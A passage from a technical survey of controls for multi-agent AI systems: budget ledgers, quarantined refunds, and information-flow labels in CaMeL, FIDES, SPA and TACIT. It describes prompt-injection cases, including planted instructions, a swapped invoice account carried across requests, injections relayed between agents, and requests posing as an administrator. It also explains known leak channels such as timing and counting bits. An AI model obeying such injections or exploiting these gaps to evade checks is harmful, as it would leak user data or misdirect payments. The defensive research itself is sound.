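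A more recent experiment suggests that a shared limit can include hidden reasoning. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) kept one ledger for all the agents in a team and counted their reasoning along with their messages and tool calls. The software limited each call to the text tokens the team had left, or to a fixed maximum if that was lower. The team limit held in all but three runs, in which the provider returned up to 1.8% more than the software had allowed. An owner with a strict limit could keep a small reserve for this.

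All these methods rely on the charges that providers report. Khan simulated a provider that reported only half of each charge, and 666 of 1,000 sessions exceeded the limit. When the provider reported only a fifth, every session exceeded it, by 138% on average. Comparing the ledger with the true bill every three calls reduced the average overrun to 23%.

The bill may be wrong too, especially when a broker passes calls to several providers. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a broker could charge twice for one genuine call and leave out another, so that every receipt looks valid. The paper's system, TokenProv, has the agent's software, the broker and the provider sign a record of each call as they pass it on. An auditor then checks that every recorded call has exactly one charge. This requires providers to sign their receipts, which an agent's owner can't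 arrange alone.

### A refund that comes too early

Sub-agents can also overspend a correctly divided budget if the runtime returns money too soon. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, give an example with a budget for two paid actions, one for each of two workers:

1. Worker B uses its action.
2. Worker A sends a payment request, but the reply gets lost.
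3. The software controlling A stops waiting, assumes that A has failed and returns its action to the parent.
4. The parent gives the returned action to B, which uses it.
5. A's original payment goes through.

The workers have now made three payments on a budget for two. Neither a lock nor an affine type would prevent this, because the program divided the budget correctly and the error was refunding A. As with the one-use payment approval, a missing reply doesn't show that no money moved.

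Zhu and Wang's protocol therefore keeps the money for an uncertain payment in a separate category, which they call quarantine. At all times,

available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + committed + forfeited = issued

Money in transit is moving from one agent to another, and committed money has paid for a confirmed action. Money stays in quarantine, however much time passes, until the outside service confirms what happened or the owner gives up on finding out and forfeits it. Automated checks detected the error in a version of the protocol that was deliberately changed to refund payments after a timeout.

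The agent runtime in *Agent libOS* (2026) similarly reserves the most an operation could cost before it starts, and releases the reservation if it can confirm that the operation never started. If the outcome is unclear and the runtime has no better measurement of the cost, it charges the full amount. The owner may lose some budget this way, but the agents can't spend the same money twice.

Zhu and Wang also point out that splitting a budget works better than sharing a balance when the connection between two agents fails. With a shared balance, neither agent can find out whether the other has spent the last dollar, so both must wait or risk spending it twice. If the parent has already split the budget, each can keep spending its own share. When their work comes back together, the software has to check where each share came from so that it doesn't count two messages about the same $5 as $10.

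### Limits on calls, time and money

An owner may want to limit more than the money an agent spends. Ye and Tan (2026) propose, in *Agent Contracts*, attaching a contract to each agent that sets separate limits on text tokens, tool calls, rounds of work, running time and money. The contract also states what counts as success and when the agent must stop. They give the example of a research system with no such limits, in which two agents asked each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a bill of $47,000.

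A parent agent can write contracts for its sub-agents, but the limits it gives them can't add up to more than its own. Ye and Tan suggest holding back 10% to 15% of the parent's budget for coordination and unexpected costs. When a sub-agent finishes under its limit, the remainder goes into a pool for the others, which restores some of the flexibility lost by splitting the budget.

The software checks usage between actions. It can count calls and rounds exactly, but it can count text tokens only after a call has finished, so one large call can push usage over the limit. In a test on 50 research topics, the limits given to sub-agents never exceeded the parent's, but one sub-agent used 56,000 text tokens against a limit of 40,000 before the software stopped it.

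Khan compared Agent Contracts with the Rust library and the Python counter, with all three checking the estimated cost before each call. None overspent, which suggests that checking in advance matters more than which system does it.

Ye and Tan also tested pairs of agents that wrote and reviewed code for 70 programming problems. With contracts, the pairs used 90% fewer text tokens on average, and usage varied far less between problems. They solved 52.9% of the problems, compared with 60% without contracts. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but a test with only 70 problems could easily miss a real drop in the success rate. The agents with contracts also had half as many rounds and received updates on their remaining budget, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the reduction in token use came from enforcement.

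### Limits set by the provider

An owner can also have the model provider enforce a limit. Errors in the agent's own software can't bypass it, because the provider refuses further requests. OpenAI's *Spend limits* describes monthly limits for a project or a whole organisation. A hard limit blocks requests once spending reaches the set amount, while an alert only sends a message and lets them continue. Spending can still slightly exceed a hard limit, because OpenAI's systems take time to register that an account has reached it.

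Under a monthly limit for a project, one task can still spend all the money. *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026) describes a narrower limit that Anthropic offers in its service for running agents. The developer sets a maximum cost for one session, and the service adds up the text-token costs of every thread in it, so parallel threads share the limit. When they reach it, the session pauses, and the developer can raise or remove the limit.

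Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a different feature with a similar name. The feature puts a running count of the remaining text tokens into the model's context, so the model can set priorities and finish its work in time. This budget is only advisory. Most of the TeamBench teams exceeded their limit even when they could read the current count, so an owner who needs a firm limit should also set an enforced one.

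A provider's spending limit covers only what that provider charges for. If agent A uses a model from OpenAI, agent B uses one from Anthropic and both can order from an online shop, neither company's limit covers their combined spending. The owner needs a separate ledger for the total. Khan recommends using both the ledger and the providers' limits, so that some limit still applies if the owner's software fails.

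## Labels that follow confidential and untrusted data

A ledger can show that the office assistant has $4 left, but not whether a sentence in its next email came from the salary file. Information-flow control deals with this problem. The runtime labels each piece of data, passes the label on to anything the agent makes from that data, and checks labels before each tool call.

### The label on a draft email

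Suppose the office manager asks the assistant to compare the company's salaries with a pay survey on a public website and email the comparison to the finance director. The salary file is confidential, but the company trusts it because it comes from payroll. Anyone can read the web page, but a stranger wrote it and may have hidden instructions in it.

| Data | Confidentiality | Trust |
|---|---|---|
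| Salary file | Confidential | Trusted |
| Web page | Public | Untrusted |
| Draft email | Confidential | Untrusted |

The draft takes the stricter value in each column. It is confidential because it may reveal salaries, and untrusted because the author of the web page may have influenced it. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, write the rule as

(c₁, i₁) ⊔ (c₂, i₂) = (c₁ ⊔ c₂, i₁ ⊓ i₂)

Here c is confidentiality and i is integrity, the usual term for how far a source is trusted. The confidentiality part follows Denning's rule for combining security classes. The integrity part is the highest level of trust that is no higher than either source's.

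A label can also list people. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives each document a list of permitted readers and combines two lists by keeping only the names on both. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a text based on both. A combined list of possible authors instead includes every name on either list, since anyone who could have written either document could have influenced the result.

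Before a tool call, the runtime compares these labels with what the tool accepts. The assistant may email the comparison to the finance director if she is on the salary file's list of readers, but not to the caterer. A payment tool might accept only trusted payee details, so it would refuse an account number copied from the web page.

### The decision that led to a step

Labels attached only to data would miss what a decision reveals, the kind of leak Denning described. Suppose the manager tells the assistant to email the caterer "Please use the cheaper menu" if the salary file shows that payroll is over budget. The message contains only the manager's own words, but a caterer who knew about the instruction would learn from it that payroll is over budget.

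Girrens and Wang therefore include the decision in the label of each step:

label of a step = label of the decision ⊔ labels of the data the step uses

Programmers call the label of the decision the program-counter label. In this example, the decision depends on the salary file, so the email counts as confidential and the runtime refuses to send it to the caterer. The same rule covers loops. If the assistant sends one message for each employee in the salary file, the number of messages reveals the number of employees.

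Tools can also add restrictions. A web search returns untrusted text even if the query came from the manager, and a payroll lookup returns confidential figures even if the query was public. The runtime therefore combines the label of the inputs with a fixed label for the tool's output.

### How labels spread

Because a language model mixes everything in its context, the simplest labelled agent that Costa and colleagues describe keeps one label for the whole context and gives that label to everything the model writes:

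1. The context contains only the manager's request, so it is public and trusted.
2. The assistant reads the salary file, and the context becomes confidential.
3. It opens the web page, and the context becomes confidential and untrusted.
4. It drafts the comparison, which gets the same label.
5. The manager asks it to order lunch. The order has nothing to do with salaries or the survey, but it also counts as confidential and untrusted, so the runtime blocks it.

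*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a problem called label explosion. Eventually every piece of data carries every restriction, so the labels no longer help distinguish dangerous actions from safe ones.

Costa and colleagues measured the effect with AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings, with prompt injections hidden in the data. With GPT-4o, checking the label of the whole context cut the share of tasks completed from 98.8% to 37.5% in banking and from 93.3% to 20% in the messaging program Slack. The share did not fall for travel tasks, because many travel tools could run in an untrusted context as long as no confidential data leaked.

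CaMeL, FIDES and SPA all try to avoid this by keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

Google DeepMind presented CaMeL in 2025. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it builds on a design he proposed in 2023, which divides the work between two models. A planning model sees the user's request and decides which tools to call. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but can't call tools. For the pay comparison, CaMeL would work as follows:

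1. The planning model reads the manager's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter runs the program. It fetches the salary file and the web page and stores each in a labelled variable, which the planning model never reads.
3. The program asks the quarantined model to write the comparison. The interpreter stores the answer in a third variable and records which variables it came from.
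4. The program calls the email tool with the director's address and the third variable. The interpreter checks the policy for that tool, then allows the call or refuses it. The system can also ask the manager about a call that fails the check.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that CaMeL's labels record where each value came from and who may read it. CaMeL's designers call these labels capabilities, but they are not references that carry a right to use something. The policies are small Python functions that inspect the labels.

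A system that uses two models still needs the labels. In an example that Willison quotes from the CaMeL paper, a user asks an agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes can send the document to the wrong person by changing the address, without changing the agent's plan. CaMeL records that the address came from the notes, so a policy can require a trusted address or the user's approval.

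*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) states CaMeL's guarantee in two parts. First, the user's request and other trusted information determine the plan, so untrusted data can affect which branch of the plan runs but cannot add steps. Second, the interpreter applies the policies to every tool call.

An attacker can still affect the content of an answer. Text hidden in the pay survey could make the quarantined model write a misleading comparison. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) adds that a summary might repeat a hidden instruction such as "forward this file", and the reader might comply.

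The guarantee assumes that the user's request is honest and that the interpreter and policies are correct. It also does not prevent some indirect leaks. In Tallam and Miller's example, a program fetches a web page n times, where n is a secret number, so the site's access log reveals n. They suggest limiting any loop whose length depends on confidential data, or combining the requests into one.

Planning in advance also makes some tasks harder. The planning model has to write code for data it hasn't seen, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a description of each tool's output format before CaMeL worked reasonably well. A request such as "do whatever this email asks" doesn't suit CaMeL, because the planning model can't read the email to find out which steps to plan.

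#### What the tests found

CaMeL's first results date from 2025. Tallam and Miller report that it completed 67% of the tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark, and *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all of the benchmark's attacks.

Peters-Gill and colleagues later tested five models on AssetOpsBench, in which one agent delegates professional tasks to four specialists. CaMeL reduced task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The researchers ran CaMeL without any security policies, so these reductions come from planning in advance, and adding label checks could block more tasks.

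On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. Most of the reduction was in attacks on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that in other studies, attacks adapted to a particular model have succeeded against every leading model tested.

All the attacks that still worked exploited labels that disappeared between agents. In one demonstration, a coordinating agent requests information about job applicants from a database agent, then instructs a notification agent to send a summary to Julie on Slack. Someone has planted an instruction in the database to email the information to an outside address. The coordinator's planning model never reads this text, but the coordinator's program pastes the summary into the instruction for the notification agent. The notification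 agent's planning model treats the whole message as its user's request and adds the email to its plan.

Each agent followed CaMeL's rules, but the team was not secure. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that some request can cause this failure in any such team that reads untrusted data, if its agents can pass the result of one tool to another. They solve this by sending the instruction and the data separately. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains tool output, and passes the data in labelled variables that the receiving agent's planning model can't read. No attack succeeded against this version, and task completion on AssetOpsBench fell by another 3.2 points on average.

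CaMeL also detects some problems late, because it checks each call only when the program reaches it. Nikolaou and colleagues describe a security agent that needs approval before it disconnects a computer from the network. If the plan omits the approval, the agent may run a long investigation before CaMeL blocks the disconnection. Their extension, CaMeLoT, searches all possible paths through the plan before any tool runs. If it finds a path that breaks a rule, it describes the path to the planning model, which can correct the plan. CaMeLoT simplifies loops to make this search possible, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

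### FIDES: hiding data and revealing some of it

Costa and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, introduced FIDES in May 2025. Its planning model chooses one step at a time, so it can react to some of what it finds:

1. When a tool returns data, FIDES compares the data's label with the label of the context.
2. If the data would make the context's label stricter, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. It can do this for separate fields, for example by hiding the body of an email but showing the date.
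3. The planning model can pass the variable to a tool unread, or ask a quarantined model a question about it. The answer goes into another variable.
4. If the planning model has to read a variable, it can open it. The context then takes on the variable's label.
5. Before each tool call, FIDES checks the labels against the tool's policy.

Costa and colleagues describe two main policies. An action with consequences, such as a payment, must come from a trusted context. A message may contain only data that all its recipients are allowed to read.

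FIDES would let the assistant compare the salaries with the survey without its planning model reading either one. The context would stay public and trusted, so the later lunch order could go through.

FIDES can also reveal a small amount of information from a hidden text. Suppose the manager asks the assistant to check three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar. The quarantined model processes the emails and answers yes or no, and the planning model receives only this answer. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the details into a variable, which the planning model passes to the calendar unread. If the planning model opened the emails itself, the context would become untrusted and FIDES would block the calendar.

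FIDES adds the type of an answer to the answer's label. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, a choice from a list carries a little more, and free text has no fixed limit. A policy can then allow an untrusted yes or no where it would block untrusted text, because an attacker can't fit an instruction into one bit.

FIDES blocks direct flows of labelled data, but someone who can see which tools the assistant calls, and in what order, may still infer something about the salaries. Costa and colleagues chose this weaker guarantee, called explicit secrecy, because a stronger one would forbid almost every outwardly visible action once the agent had read confidential data. They also assume that the user, the models, the tool descriptions and the labels are trustworthy.

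#### Checks for safety, hiding for usefulness

In the 2025 experiments with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. Hiding data without checking policies reduced this to 21. A simpler defence, which removes unneeded tools before the agent starts, let through about as many. With policy checks, no attack succeeded against either FIDES or the simple agent that keeps one label for its whole context. The checks therefore provided the security, and hiding data helped the agent finish more tasks under them.

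| Tasks completed | Ordinary agent, no checks | One label for the context | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

On average, FIDES completed about eight percentage points more of the tasks than the agent with one label. With o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, the advantage grew to 16 points, partly because o1 was better at working with variables. Over 40% of the banking and Slack tasks required the agent to choose its actions after reading data, compared with 5% of the office tasks. For example, some banking tasks involved following the instructions in a file, which the policy is meant to prevent if the file is untrusted.

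The zero-attack result depends on accurate labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in AgentDojo used it, but a company doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use. Hiding data from an agent can also lead it to make poor decisions that break no rule. In one banking task, the agent had to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. It judged a payment suspicious by its size, without opening the untrusted description, and changed the password. FIDES allowed this because the agent had used only trusted data.

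FIDES has since become available to developers. Microsoft (2026) announced in May that it had added an experimental version to its Agent Framework.

### SPA: labels that last between requests

An agent that remembers earlier work can also carry an attack from one request to another. Girrens and Wang give the example of an agent that reads an invoice on Monday and saves its details, including a payment account that an attacker has swapped in. On Tuesday the user asks the agent to pay that invoice, and the agent could send the money to the attacker without reading any new untrusted text.

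SPA, which Girrens and Wang published in August 2026, stores the label with the data and uses it again on Tuesday:

1. The planning model reads Tuesday's request and a list describing the stored results. The list might mention "payment details from the Acme invoice", but it doesn't include the details themselves.
2. The planning model writes a complete plan in a small language with six kinds of step: retrieve a stored result, call a tool, ask the quarantined model, show something to the user, choose between branches, and repeat steps.
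3. A checker works through the plan before any tool runs. It calculates a label for each step, including the label of any decision that led to it, and rejects the plan if a tool can't accept the result.
4. If the plan passes, an interpreter runs it exactly as written.
5. SPA saves the new results with their labels and descriptions for later requests.

In the Acme example, the plan retrieves an account number that SPA labelled untrusted on Monday. If the payment tool accepts only trusted accounts, the checker rejects the plan. The quarantined model can't remove the untrusted label by rewriting or summarising the invoice, because its output takes on the restrictions of everything it reads.

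SPA would reject the email about the cheaper menu because its guarantee covers both data and decisions. When an answer to the user would break a rule, SPA removes the forbidden part and shows the rest. After any other violation, it ends the request without giving the planning model a second attempt. Girrens and Wang want to prevent the model from revising an unsafe plan until some version passes. CaMeLoT, by contrast, sends a failed plan back for repair.

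The guarantee depends on the company setting the right policy for each tool. Misleading tool descriptions are another risk, because the planning model reads them before it writes the plan. SPA has an optional mode in which the planning model describes the tools it needs and the software looks for matches. About three-quarters of runs in this mode failed because the software couldn't find a match.

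Girrens and Wang tested SPA with GPT-5.4-nano, a small model, on AgentDojo and on a version that divides each task into several requests.

| Test | Label checks | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single request | Off | 53.0% | 0.4% |
| Single request | On | 29.0% | 0.0% |
| Several requests | Off | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Several requests | On | 35.3% | 0.2% |

Two of the successful attacks in the last row were scoring errors, because SPA had rejected those plans before they ran.

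In the first test, the label checks lowered task completion by 24 points and stopped only four attacks out of 949. Planning in advance had already defeated almost all of the others. The checks may still be necessary, because the benchmark relies mainly on planted instructions and, as Girrens and Wang acknowledge, hardly tests attacks that stay in storage until a later request, such as the changed Acme account. SPA's stored labels are meant to stop those attacks.

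The planning model usually found the stored data it needed, even though that data was hidden from it. With label checks on, later plans retrieved a suitable result 89.9% of the time when an earlier request had saved one.

### Comparing the three designs

| | CaMeL | FIDES | SPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the model plans | Once, before reading data | One step at a time | Once for each request |
| When the software checks labels | At each tool call | At each tool call | Before any tool runs |
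| Can the planning model read untrusted text? | No | Yes, but its later actions face stricter checks | No |
| Can decisions leak information? | Some can, for example through the length of a loop | Yes | Not through the plan's branches and loops |
| Tests with newer models | 13.4 points fewer tasks completed with the two strongest models, without label checks | 50.1% completed without human approval, using o3-mini | 29.0% completed, using GPT-5.4-nano |

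Readers can't use the last row to rank the designs, because the researchers used different models and tests. FIDES suits tasks where the agent must react to what it reads, while SPA gives stronger protection when the steps are known in advance.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) report a newer FIDES result in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*. They argue that comparisons of task completion are unfair to labelled agents, because many ordinary agents rely on a person to approve each important action. When they counted approvals over all the tasks completed with o3-mini, an ordinary agent needed 48 and FIDES needed 19. Labels can save people work because the agent has to ask only about actions that fail a check.

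### Who may relax a label

Strict labels would prevent the company from publishing its average salary, even if the manager wanted to publish it. Systems therefore need controlled exceptions. Declassification lowers the confidentiality of data so that more people can read it, and endorsement lets the system treat untrusted data as trusted. Researchers disagree about who should authorize these exceptions and how much each one should cover.

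One answer is to treat the user's request as permission. If the manager asks the assistant to send the salary file to an outside auditor, the rules in Costa and colleagues' paper can allow it even though the auditor isn't on the list of readers. Costa and colleagues assume the manager intended the release as long as no untrusted text has influenced the context. But the model may misunderstand an honest request and send too much, and labels can't reveal that mistake.

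Kolluri and colleagues prefer to ask the user when the agent needs to read untrusted data. Their system, PRUDENTIA, extends FIDES by telling the planning model about the labels and policies. Suppose an email contains ten tasks that each require a trusted context. Under FIDES, the user must approve ten actions after the agent opens the email. With PRUDENTIA, the user can endorse the email once, and the agent can then do all ten tasks. The model chooses when to ask, but only the user can endorse the data.

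With OpenAI's o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed about 19 approvals or endorsements over the tasks it completed, compared with 37 for FIDES, and completed nearly as many tasks (73.2% against 75.7%). These counts assume the user gives every approval the task needs. A user who endorses an email also endorses any instruction hidden in it, so a careless endorsement can do more harm than a careless approval of one action. Kolluri and colleagues leave to future work the design of a screen that would help users notice such instructions.

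PRUDENTIA's designers deliberately left out declassification. Whether the company should release the salaries depends on who will receive them and why, so the designers think a user should approve each message instead of marking the file as public. This seems sensible, because approving an email to the auditor doesn't also permit one to the caterer.

Each of these requests adds to the prompts that users may approve without reading. Writing policies in advance is also hard, and Willison finds it difficult even after two decades working in application security. Tallam and Miller suggest matching the level of approval to the risk. An agent could read public or open internal data after a basic check, and ask for a quick confirmation before using untrusted data to move a file within the user's own workspace. Emails and payments would keep the full checks and need stronger approval. The company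 would still have to classify every tool, and a classification mistake would affect every user.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes using evidence about where data came from. If a software company has signed its documentation, for example, a policy might let an agent follow instructions there that the agent would ignore on an unsigned page. A signature doesn't make the text safe, so the paper says that only a policy may relax the label and that the runtime must still check each action.

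### Finer and graded labels

More precise labels would reduce the need for exceptions. SPA combines the labels of all the inputs to a tool, so one untrusted input is enough to block the call. Girrens and Wang suggest setting separate requirements for each input. A payment might need a trusted account and amount but allow an untrusted note to the recipient. FIDES already supports such policies and can, for example, require a trusted recipient for a message but allow untrusted text in its body. Tallam and Miller propose building the labels into the planning language's types, so that software could reject a plan that would leak data before it runs.

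Precise labels are harder to maintain inside a model's context. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests labelling whole messages, or labelling web text by the site it came from, because individual text tokens don't show where one source's influence ends. This labels the model's inputs precisely, but not its outputs.

Some researchers therefore try to identify which inputs influenced an answer. In one method that Costa and colleagues describe, software picks out the influential messages and has the model write the answer again from those alone. If the assistant's lunch order depended only on the menu, the new version would not need the salary file's label. However, the software uses the full context to choose the messages, so its choice could still reveal a little about what it left out.

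*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also suggests graded labels, which would estimate how much information an output carries about each source. The company's average salary, for example, would get a lower confidentiality grade than a list of individual salaries. An owner would have to decide how much information an output may reveal, and the estimate could be wrong, whereas a simple "confidential" label doesn't require one.

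The yes-or-no answers in FIDES are a basic form of graded label, but FIDES gives each answer the same label however many came before it. One answer about the salary file reveals at most one bit, while twenty answers can distinguish more than a million possibilities. A policy that allows answers one at a time therefore also needs a count of how many the agent has already received.

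## Summarising confidential contracts with type-checked code

SPA checks a whole plan before any tool runs, but the plan can contain only six kinds of step. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar check to programs in Scala 3, a general-purpose programming language. In the paper's system, TACIT, the agent can act only by submitting Scala code. A compiler first checks whether the code could leak classified data or use access the agent doesn't have. If so, none of the code runs, and the agent can read the error message and try again.

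Suppose a company asks an agent to compare two versions of a contract and summarise the changes. The agent's model runs on another company's servers, and the text of the contracts must not reach the model. A sandbox, which limits the files and network addresses a program can use, wouldn't prevent this leak, because the agent is allowed both to read the contracts and to contact its model.

### A program that handles contracts the agent can't read

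The agent can use a document database, an output file, a tool that lists the differences between two texts, and a helper model that writes summaries but can't call tools. The database returns each contract in a wrapper called `Classified`. In simplified form, the agent's program could look like this:

```scala
val pair    = oldContract.aggregate(newContract)
val changes = pair.map((a, b) => diff(a, b))
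val summary = changes.map(text => summarize(text))
writeClassified("summary.txt", summary)
```

The first line puts both contracts in one wrapper. The next two lines use `map`, which applies a function to the wrapped text and puts the result in a new wrapper. The last line saves the summary in a protected file. The agent's model writes all four lines without seeing either contract, so instructions hidden in a contract can't reach the model.

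Opening a wrapper requires a capability called `CanAccess`, which the agent doesn't have. If the agent prints the summary, its context receives only "Classified(****)", while the user sees the real text on a separate channel. The wrapper also lasts from one request to the next. If the user later asks how long the summary is, the agent can write code to compute the length, and again only the user sees the answer.

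### How a type lists capabilities

In most programming languages, a type describes what kind of value something is, such as text or a number. Capture checking, an experimental feature of Scala 3, adds a list of the capabilities that the value can reach. Suppose `f` is a capability to write to a file. The compiler gives these two functions different types:

```scala
(s: String) => s.toUpperCase          // String -> String
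(s: String) => { f.write(s); s }      // String ->{f} String
```

Both functions take and return text, but the second also writes the text to the file, so `f` appears in its type. The compiler works out from the code what each type must list, so the agent can't leave anything out. Indirect access counts too. If a logging tool writes to `f`, the compiler won't accept a function that uses the tool as one that accesses nothing.

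A function that reaches no capabilities is called pure. It can compute a result from its input but can't write files, send messages or print. The plain arrow in the definition of `map` means that it accepts only pure functions:

```scala
def map[U](op: T -> U): Classified[U]

contract.map(s => s.toUpperCase)      // accepted
contract.map { s => f.write(s); s }   // rejected
```

Odersky and colleagues call this local purity, because only the code that handles classified text has to be pure. The rest of the program can still write files and use the network. The compiler rejects a function that can reach `f` even if the line that writes to the file would never run.

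Local purity also prevents many leaks through decisions. For example, the agent can't write a program that emails a supplier only if the contract contains a penalty clause, because code outside `map` can't read the contract and the function inside `map` can't send email.

A function could still reveal that a contract contains the clause by stopping with an error when it finds it. Scala's *Safe Mode*, a guide to the restricted form of the language for untrusted code, explains that errors such as division by zero are too common for the compiler to track, so the software that runs the agent's code has to catch them. TACIT can keep a caught error in the wrapper, so the agent doesn't learn what went wrong.

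### File access that ends with its block

TACIT also uses types to limit how long an agent's code can hold a capability. To open files, the code requests access to a folder and supplies a block of instructions. The block receives a file-system capability, here called `fs`, which stops working when the block ends. An agent might try to keep the access by returning a function that reads a file later:

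```scala
val readLater = requestFileSystem("/data") { fs =>
  () => fs.access("plan.txt").read()
}                                     // rejected
```

The returned function can reach `fs`, so its type would have to be `() ->{fs} String`. But `fs` has no meaning outside the block, so the compiler can't give `readLater` a valid type and rejects the program. It also rejects attempts to store `fs` in a list or in a variable outside the block.

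PORTICO, the system that closes a coding agent's file access when its tests pass, refuses an old handle when the agent tries to use it. TACIT never starts a program that would keep the handle past the end of its block. But the agent's own code sets where the block ends, and the agent can request the same folder again in its next program. To end access permanently, an owner must change which folders the agent may request.

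As with PORTICO, text the code has read from an unclassified file remains available after the access ends. Only the `Classified` wrapper still restricts information after the code has read it.

### No limit on repeated use

A type lists which capabilities a function can reach, but not how often it uses them, so a function that writes to `f` once has the same type as one that writes a thousand times. Capture checking does not limit a value to one use, as an affine type could, or count payments or queries, as a ledger could. Odersky and colleagues suggest adding rate limits to TACIT's library as future work.

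A pure function can take longer to run when a contract contains a certain clause, so anyone who can time the program can learn whether the clause is there. TACIT isn't designed to prevent timing leaks. Each timed run might reveal only one bit, but the bits add up over many programs, as they do with the yes-or-no answers in FIDES.

### Attempts to extract secrets

To test the wrapper, Odersky and colleagues built a software project with a folder of API keys, a database and confidential documents. They paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with ten prompt injections, and added 11 requests in which a user tried to obtain the secrets, sometimes by posing as an administrator. They ran each model through all 131 trials twice, once with the secrets in wrappers and once with them as ordinary text. The completion figures cover only the 120 trials with ordinary tasks.

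| Model | Secrets | Trials with a leak | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Wrapped | 0 of 131 | 99.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Ordinary text | 2 of 131 | 83.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Wrapped | 0 of 131 | 90.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Ordinary text | 11 of 131 | 88.3% |

The wrapper made the most difference with MiniMax, which revealed secrets in response to eight of the 11 malicious requests when run without it. Claude resisted every prompt injection even when the secrets were ordinary text, so its results provide little evidence that the wrapper helps against such attacks. Claude completed fewer tasks without the wrapper partly because it sometimes stopped to warn the user about an injection or ran out of time.

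The zeros are expected by design, since the agent's output can contain a wrapped secret only if some part of TACIT fails. The completion rates are more informative because they show that agents could still do useful work with data they couldn't see, such as summarising an incident report or removing names from employee reviews.

Odersky and colleagues also ran TACIT on AgentDojo, the benchmark that CaMeL, FIDES and SPA used. The benchmark scored one of about 1,900 attacks as successful. The user had asked for one hotel, and an attacker had planted a recommendation for another in the reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews, and the scorer counted any mention of the second hotel as a success for the attacker.

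The next table compares the share of tasks completed with CaMeL's published results for the same models.

| Tasks | CaMeL, Gemini 2.5 Pro | TACIT, Gemini 2.5 Pro | CaMeL, o4-mini | TACIT, o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 52.8% | 56.9% | 62.5% | 59.0% |
| Office work | 53.8% | 50.5% | 81.4% | 52.9% |
| Slack | 48.6% | 40.0% | 68.6% | 47.6% |
| Travel | 1.4% | 64.3% | 74.3% | 68.6% |

With o4-mini, TACIT completed 29 percentage points fewer of the office tasks than the other system and 21 points fewer of the Slack tasks, so Odersky and colleagues are being generous to TACIT when they describe the two as comparable.

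These tests may also provide little evidence about local purity. The tools for sending money and email don't require a capability, and the agents' instructions mention side effects inside the functions given to `map`, so those functions could apparently send messages. If so, the attacks probably failed mainly because the agent's model never read the untrusted text.

### Typed code compared with ordinary tool calls

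Odersky and colleagues tested whether writing Scala makes agents perform worse, using the airline and retail tasks of τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer service conversations. Each model did every task ten times with ordinary tool calls and ten times with typed code.

| Model | Airline, tool calls | Airline, typed code | Retail, tool calls | Retail, typed code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 43.8% | 45.2% | 53.3% | 57.0% |
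| MiniMax M2.5 | 58.4% | 61.0% | 75.1% | 77.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 57.8% | 58.6% | 74.6% | 75.5% |

Typed code did slightly better in every comparison except SWE-bench Lite. Odersky and colleagues think the compiler's error messages and the clearer format of tool results helped. At most 8% of the programs needed retries, usually one or two. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software bugs, MiniMax fixed 41.7% with typed code and 43.3% with tool calls.

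In the customer service tests, the agent could read the ordinary values that its tools returned, such as reservations. The results therefore show that writing typed Scala reduces performance only slightly, but they don't show how working with hidden data affects it. The AgentDojo results are better evidence on hidden data, and there o4-mini's performance fell much more.

*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a later system from the same research group, had more trouble. It lets a model write code that also controls the agent's own loop and starts sub-agents. On 392 customer service tasks, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 76% with LACUNA and 90% with ordinary tool calls. A 14-point drop would matter to most companies, though the paper calls the results "on par". The compiler also rejected 89% of the programs that the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote for telecom tasks. Rejected code can't do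 any harm, but a model makes little progress if it can't write Scala that the compiler accepts.

LACUNA also let through eight of about 1,900 AgentDojo attacks. Zhao and colleagues note that types can't stop an attacker from persuading a model to misuse a capability that the task needs. If an agent must be able to email anyone, the compiler will accept an email to the wrong person.

### What the company has to trust

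The company has to trust the compiler, TACIT's library, the runtime that executes accepted code, and the helper model, but not the agent's model, the code that model writes, or the text of the contracts.

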